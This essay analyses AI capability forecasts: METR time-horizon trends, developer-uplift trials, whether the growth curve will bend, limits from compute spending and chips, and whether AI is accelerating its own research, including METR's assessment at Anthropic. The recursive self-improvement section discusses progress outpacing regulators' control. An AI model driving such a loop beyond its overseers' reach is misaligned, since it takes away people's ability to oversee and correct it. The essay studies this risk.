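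Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% implies about 7 to 10 hours at 80%. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, he gets similar ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The gap is still very large, at a little over five doublings.

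Part of it may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, perhaps because the data they need doesn't exist. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others. By Ord's formula, that alone cuts the 80% horizon by almost three quarters, but the 50% horizon by only a quarter. METR designs its tasks to be fair, so its suite has few impossible ones.

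Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. That would damage the forecasts more than his other claim, because it would mean that the horizon doubles more slowly on real work than on test tasks and that the delay will keep growing. But four months is only about one doubling at the recent rate, too short to establish a trend. OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of the same length became harder over the summer, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents' ability.

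### Whether AI makes developers faster

In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

At the time, METR's chart showed the best models' horizons at about an hour, which seems hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, compared the two results in a talk at AI Engineer's 2025 conference. One study measured what AI can finish alone, and the other measured what happens when people use it in their existing work. The developers' experience probably accounts for much of the difference. METR's task lengths reflect how long the work takes newcomers to a project. The staff who maintained METR's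 own code were 5 to 18 times as fast. At that speed, a developer might do an hour-long task in 3 to 12 minutes, and writing instructions for an AI and checking its answer could easily take longer.

The slowdown has since ended. In a later trial, newer models appeared to speed developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer trusts this kind of experiment to measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. The remaining tasks were the ones where AI helped least, so the true effect was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks run side by side, timing each one separately misses most of the benefit.

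METR's newest design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems. Every participant in the pilot worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and counted only active human time, up to eight hours. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

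The pilot compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either than without AI. The task is also tidy, because it can be scored by time. Still, people were faster with the newer model at a job that takes most of a day, and this setup is closer to ordinary working conditions than testing an agent on its own.

### Other fields and open problems

METR also found exponential trends in other kinds of work, but the horizons differ widely. Horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributed in January 2026 partly to the models' poor vision. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if screen-based work improves as fast as software has, it lags by about two to four years. For making coffee in the real world, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's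 horizon at about two minutes.

In some work, longer tasks are no harder for models. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid, which ought to reflect the hours involved. OpenAI found that the more expensive jobs were no harder for a model than the cheap ones, and the METR researcher who reported this did not know why. METR's choice of tasks also complicates the comparison with real work. Like most benchmark designers, METR mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, whereas employers don't select jobs this way.

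The best evidence that models can do more than pass tests comes from previously unsolved problems. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, well-known critics of the AI industry, argued in *「超知能」近づく？* that the mathematical results AI companies announced over the summer of 2026 were less novel than they appeared. Whether or not that criticism was right at the time, it does not apply to later results.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for some 25 years. The conjecture was that, in the worst case, the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within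 days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November, and on 4 December OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. No developer could have trained a model on the answers to these problems, because none existed. METR's method can't assign the problems a length, because it uses human completion times and no human had solved them.

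These results are strong evidence that AI can succeed at more than exercises written for it, but much weaker evidence about how well it does messy work. Mathematicians had long agreed on a precise statement of each problem, and a program can check a proof line by line, so a model can fail many times without consequence and keep the attempt that works. The announcements also report the problems AI solved but not how many it tried and failed to solve, so they give no success rate to compare with METR's 50%.

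## Whether the trend can be projected forward

The third premise is that AI capability will keep growing exponentially for long enough to matter. No exponential growth lasts forever. The podcast host Wiblin pointed out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in the first half of 2026 that, at the same rate, it would have equalled the world's current GDP by early 2028. METR's time horizons will also stop growing exponentially at some point, and the risk of loss of control depends on how capable AI will be by then. The chart gives surprisingly little information about that.

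### What a ceiling looks like from below

A horizon that follows a logistic curve has the formula

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the date of the bend and k sets the rate of growth. Long before the bend, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula reduces to an exponential, L·e^(−km) × e^(kt). Data from that period reveal k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L or m separately. A ceiling twice as high with a bend one doubling later produces the same early curve, and so does a ceiling 1,000 times as high with a bend ten doublings later.

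A logistic curve separates slowly from the exponential it matches early on. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential and its growth rate has fallen by 10%. The same holds for any percentage. The table shows the effect on a horizon that initially doubled every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time implied by current growth |
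|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 20% | 5 months |
| 50% (the bend) | 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 80% | 20 months |

METR's measurements are too noisy to reveal the slowdown in the early rows. METR says the confidence interval for a single model often extends from half the estimate to double it, so a model measured at the bend could still appear to be on the exponential. The estimated doubling time of 131 days is more precise, but if horizons had reached a fifth of their ceiling, it would have lengthened only to 164 days, barely outside the confidence interval. A trend with no visible slowdown could therefore have as few as two or three doublings left, or it could have 20.

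Moss's four curves fit METR's data equally well but give different forecasts. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which uses data up to GPT-5.2, steady exponential growth reaches month-long tasks in September 2028, and an accelerating curve reaches them in November 2027. For tasks that would take one person 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either task length.

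### A bend in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's trend was nearing a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, choosing the ceiling, steepness and inflection point that minimised the average squared error. They estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

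They said that both this alternative and continued exponential growth were plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in its abstract.

The errors of 27 and 340 are much weaker evidence than they look, because squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, so a curve that made it 100 times too long would be off by 3.3 minutes and add about 11 to the sum of squares. A curve that was 20% off for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, would add about 750. An average of 340 over 15 models is a total of 5,100, which a miss of 71 minutes on one recent model could produce.

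METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counts the same for every model and a 100-fold error counts very heavily. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because METR's curve was never meant to minimise errors in minutes. They also note that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

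Later models provide a fairer test. On the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated a time horizon of somewhat under two hours for o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The horizon in early June was therefore about two hours. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so an inflection in early June would imply a ceiling of about four hours, or 4.6 at most.

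Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about 4.8 hours on that suite. METR added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but it isn't among the 15 models. Including it would not have settled the matter, because the upper end of METR's interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR had changed its task suite by then, and the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours, or seven at most. Opus 4.6 might still fit under that ceiling, since its interval starts at 5.3 hours, but the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. Exaggerated task lengths don't explain the difference either. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, recent models' horizons fell by only 10%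 to 15%.

These results rule out a logistic curve that bends in June 2025, but growth could still be logistic because a curve with a higher ceiling fits all the data so far.

Ge and colleagues write that METR had ruled out an early plateau because its own logistic fit put the bend far in the future. On its website, METR claims only that growth has not slowed and that ceilings estimated from early data are unreliable. For example, one estimate put the ceiling at four hours, and the next few models passed it. But if the data can't locate a ceiling, they can't show that it is far away either.

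### S-curves on top of S-curves

Ge and colleagues have a better argument in their other model, which splits progress into two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and the other is training to reason step by step. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b and r are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Fitting the curves to METR's data puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

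Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for b and r, which gave a squared error of 2,875, against 204 for the logistic curves. This gap overstates the case against exponential growth. If reasoning contributes nothing, the exponential version is METR's curve, which has an error of only 340. The error of 2,875 is so high because they fitted the model to passes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards scored it in minutes.

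A theorem in the paper shows why progress made of S-curves can look exponential. It assumes several technologies whose contributions multiply, each following a logistic curve, with bends at equal intervals. Before the first bend, they are all growing exponentially, so their product is too. Each technology stops adding to the growth rate once it bends. For example, if three technologies are improving and the horizon doubles every four months, it will double every six months once one levels off and every twelve once two have. After the last one bends, the product never rises more than fourfold.

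The theorem therefore predicts that doubling times will get longer, but METR has recorded them getting shorter. Its estimate is 196 days for the whole record and 89 days for the period since 2024. The mismatch arises because the theorem assumes that all the technologies are improving from the start, whereas reasoning models arrived only in 2024. If each technology does follow an S-curve, the doubling time can stay constant only if new technologies start improving as old ones level off.

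The predicted bends have not shown up so far. In 2026, OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, showed faster improvement than the earlier trend. Two indexes of overall capability, the ECI and METR's MCI, stayed on their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. This is only a hypothesis, but faster improvement in text prediction is hard to reconcile with base ability having levelled off since 2024.

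The bend in reasoning is also doubtful. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about seven hours in July 2026. After that, the two-part model allows only a little more than one doubling, to about 15 hours, or perhaps 25 after adjusting for METR's newer tasks. In November, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again, but the growth shows no sign of levelling off.

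The trend's dependence on new technologies remains a serious objection to projecting it forward. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each improved until they reached their limits, and each new generation raised the record. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Nobody could have predicted from the earlier rise which generation would be the last.

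AI may need fewer breakthroughs than this comparison suggests. When coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. The best explanation he had heard was that developers had used more data and computing power, which led models to make fewer mistakes at each step. If so, the trend depends partly on whether developers can keep increasing both.

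### Money, chips and data

The world's computing power for AI was tripling every year as of mid-2026, according to Wiblin, and the industry was on course to spend about $600 billion on data centres and other equipment that year. Companies order chips and plan data centres well in advance, so the next year or two of growth can already be partly predicted.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider trends in computing power and investment some of the more reliable inputs to a forecast. (AI models drafted most of this RAND review under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.)

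Demand for computing power still exceeded supply in July. Wiblin reports that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, although the price of computing power had fallen about 30% a year over the previous decade. For the investment to pay off, the new data centres will need to earn about $600 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026.

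Computing power can't keep tripling every year for long, however. If its price falls 30% a year, tripling the amount means spending 2.1 times as much. From $600 billion in 2026, spending would pass $2.5 trillion in 2028 and reach nearly $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world economy. With chip rents rising instead of falling, spending would reach that level sooner. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, the growth of computing power will have to slow by about 2030.

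Even within that limit, four more years would allow seven doublings at the original seven-month pace and 13 at the recent one. Seven doublings from 40 hours is about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

Physical limits could come earlier. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. Computing power has grown faster because chips have improved and chipmakers have shifted more of their capacity to AI, but that shift must end once all their capacity is used for AI. Data centres also need electricity, and power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

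Data is harder to forecast. Developers can't count on a growing supply of human writing for training, but they have found other sources, including text that models generate and problems whose answers a computer can check. Alexander points out that nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways around this limit.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may also have given progress a temporary boost. Suppose a developer starts by giving it 1% of its computing power for training, then increases that amount tenfold each year while the total triples. Reinforcement learning's share would be 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. A fourth tenfold increase would take more computing power than the developer has for all training, so from then on reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total. On this argument, the doubling time for horizons should move back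 towards seven months once developers can no longer easily raise that share.

That logic is sound for one input, but the timing depends on shares that developers rarely publish. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months according to Faisal, shows no such drift yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied progress inside Anthropic in November and found no strong diminishing returns.

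### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions that AI was about to stall have a poor record. Wiblin recalls that from 2022 onwards people kept predicting that progress would hit a wall, each time for a different reason, and it never did. In early 2026 he published an explanation of why experts had become more pessimistic about the pace of AI, but the mood had reversed before it came out. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

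Forecasters in other fields have made the same mistake. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year, but it continued. Alexander chose his examples to make his point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. They do show that knowing a trend will eventually end is no reason to expect it to end now.

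Extending METR's trend has worked better, but the result depended heavily on the doubling time chosen. When METR published the trend in March 2025, the best model it had tested had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months, METR's headline rate, would have raised that to about seven hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 32. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, so a forecast at the headline rate would have been too low by a factor of more than five, even though horizons kept growing exponentially.

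Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 fell between those two rates. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Cotra then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure them. Judging by METR's November figure, she raised her forecast too much in response to one surprising model.

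In other cases, optimists have predicted faster progress than occurred. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, recalls that there had seemed to be a reasonably strong case for very fast progress that year. Developers were expanding reinforcement learning so quickly that time horizons might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The expansion happened but produced no large jump, and models passed eight hours about half a year later.

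The overshoot is much larger for real work. Naam calculates that the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, implies task lengths 111 times those OpenAI sees in its research and 114 times those at Google. Part of this overshoot comes from the gap between tests and everyday work, so a forecaster could be right about METR's chart and still be wrong about what AI can do in the workplace.

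Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of more distant milestones are almost impossible to score because so few of the predicted dates have arrived. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too cautious, and forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should do so now.

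Alexander suggests that anyone who distrusts all these forecasts use Lindy's law, the rule that a process nobody understands has about an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. He dates the current trend to 2019, so by this rule it has about an even chance of lasting another seven years. Under the simplest distribution that fits the rule, a trend that has lasted a years has an n/(a + n) chance of ending within the next n years. For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%.

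The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The faster growth since the first reasoning models is only a little over two years old, and by the same formula it has a 47% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law therefore supports continued growth more strongly than it supports a four-month doubling time. Alexander recommends the law only for people who know nothing about a trend's causes, but the limits on spending and chips are already fairly clear.

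### How much the choice of curve matters

Three curves that start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 give these dates. The logistic curve has a ceiling of five times the current horizon, which is about the lowest ceiling that would be hard to detect in METR's data.

| Growth from November 2026 | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
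| Doubles every 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 200 hours | December 2027 | Never |

All three projections reach month-long tasks within 15 months, so the forecast for that milestone hardly depends on whether growth is exponential, but the forecast for year-long tasks depends on it completely. The third premise is therefore fairly safe if month-long software tasks are enough to make AI hard to control, and much less certain if the danger begins only with year-long ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them revise their plans, and METR's results are already close to one of their examples, AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help.

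The scale may stop working for tasks longer than a month. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small fault, but they can divide up most of a project that takes many months. Once AI agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers, splitting a large project into pieces and assigning them to other agents. Horizons measured in one person's working time could then rise sharply without a matching increase in any single agent's ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

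## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI does more and more of AI research, progress could speed up as AI improves, and regulators and safety researchers who had been keeping pace could fall behind within months. This feedback, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason for thinking that progress could become too fast to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

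The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

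*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that Good was too sure of an intelligence explosion. Each successor might be so much harder to design than the last that progress slows anyway, or the machine might have to wait for something that better design can't supply, such as more chips.

### When feedback leads to acceleration

A standard economic model of research makes the disagreement precise:

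growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology and E is research effort, including people, computing power and any AI that does research. λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate of A. β sets how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

Cunningham and colleagues measure A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. This is a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that A has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times more efficient to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

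For most of that time, people did the research, and companies offset its rising difficulty by hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require feedback, so a straight line on METR's chart isn't evidence of feedback.

If AI supplies all the effort and E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). It stays constant if λ equals β, rises if λ is larger and falls if λ is smaller. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

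| Doubling of A | λ larger than β by 0.2 | λ equal to β | λ smaller than β by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| 20th | 0.9 months | 12 months | 14 years |

In the second column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. This is a mathematical version of Good's explosion, though real technology would reach some limit first. In the last column, progress still slows even though AI does all its own research, so fully automating AI research is not enough to cause an explosion.

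### Estimating the strength of the loop

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth rates. Growth stays steady only when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. When growth is steady, λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by that of E.

Cunningham and colleagues take both rates largely from Epoch AI. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power, which puts λ/β at about 1, on the boundary. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) also drew on evidence about how much research effort improves algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

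But research effort may not rise in proportion to A, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research a better model adds. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that gain also doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. They based this on Anthropic engineers' report that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

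That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. A newer estimate from Epoch, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, is tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, λ/β would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would exceed it. One estimate for small models is much lower, at 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 42%.

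### How scarce computing power could break the loop

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips could generate far more ideas than it could test.

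How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour gives ten times the effort with the same computing power. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, the extra labour adds almost nothing once the chips are fully used. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power from companies' past choices, but their results were inconclusive.

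Eth and Davidson think there are workarounds for this bottleneck and for another, the months it takes to train a model from scratch. For example, with more efficient algorithms, experiments and training runs need less computing power, so the same chips can do more of them.

That reply is weaker if better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. Some research suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If so, a company that stopped adding chips might gain little from new algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. They might have found other kinds if that growth had stopped.

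AI could also be good at only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI made one of them need almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion would require extraordinary growth over a long period, so anyone who predicts one needs very good evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find and bottlenecks to slow the process. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance, for example at chess.

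Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took over 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so λ/β is around five. Progress can therefore still accelerate as ideas become much harder to find, if better technology supplies the extra researchers.

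Better AI may not produce a proportional increase in research effort, just as denser chips don't produce more chip researchers. Thorstad's doubts are most persuasive about this step, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence.

The chess example is harder to interpret because chess ratings, like ECI points, can rise steadily while another measure grows exponentially. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much additional research each improvement produces, which chess ratings don't measure.

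### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

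METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

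When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but that interpretation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. The absence of internal models may partly explain why public indexes such as the ECI stayed on their earlier trends in 2026.

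METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material, but it said much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence supports some acceleration at Anthropic, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the claim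 that AI caused most of it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document.

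AI progress crosses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

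### What a doubling implies

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. If experiments and labour matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must become nine times as productive to triple the contribution from algorithms. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas.

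Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In May, METR (2026) warned that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

A doubled rate of progress isn't enough to show that the loop sustains itself. If AI made research effort ten times as large and then stopped getting better at research, progress would jump, then slow towards its old rate as the remaining ideas became harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up.

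Cotra's estimate can be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. If labour and experiments matter equally, a tenfold increase in labour raises total research effort about 3.2-fold. Spread over the same 16 ECI points as before, that is roughly 7% per point, which is half the main threshold of 15% and about equal to the lower threshold that follows from Epoch's newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would reduce the average, but the gain per point may have been much larger in recent months.

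### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

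However, The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

These statements may be compatible. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean only that AI helps to build its successors, and AI could do a lot of that work while overall progress stayed steady because the work was getting harder. But "a major factor" in recent gains suggests that AI made a noticeable difference, and neither statement was accompanied by an outside investigation like METR's. Google DeepMind's steady index and the lower figure METR found for all developers are reasons not to assume that the whole industry has sped up as much as Anthropic.

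### Whether AI can choose experiments

If computing power limits AI research, AI can help by choosing experiments that yield more information per chip. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming and was the same in every run. Each run allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

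Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

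The final results improved much more slowly. Models' scores relative to the experts, based on the quality of the best solution after 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

One likely reason for the difference is that progress on a problem slows over time. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and reaches 95% of their final score in the first 20. A model that is about 5% better throughout would match the expert's final score after 20 hours and count as twice as efficient. Small gains in quality can therefore look like large gains in efficiency. Both measures are useful, but the quality measure shows no sign of an explosion.

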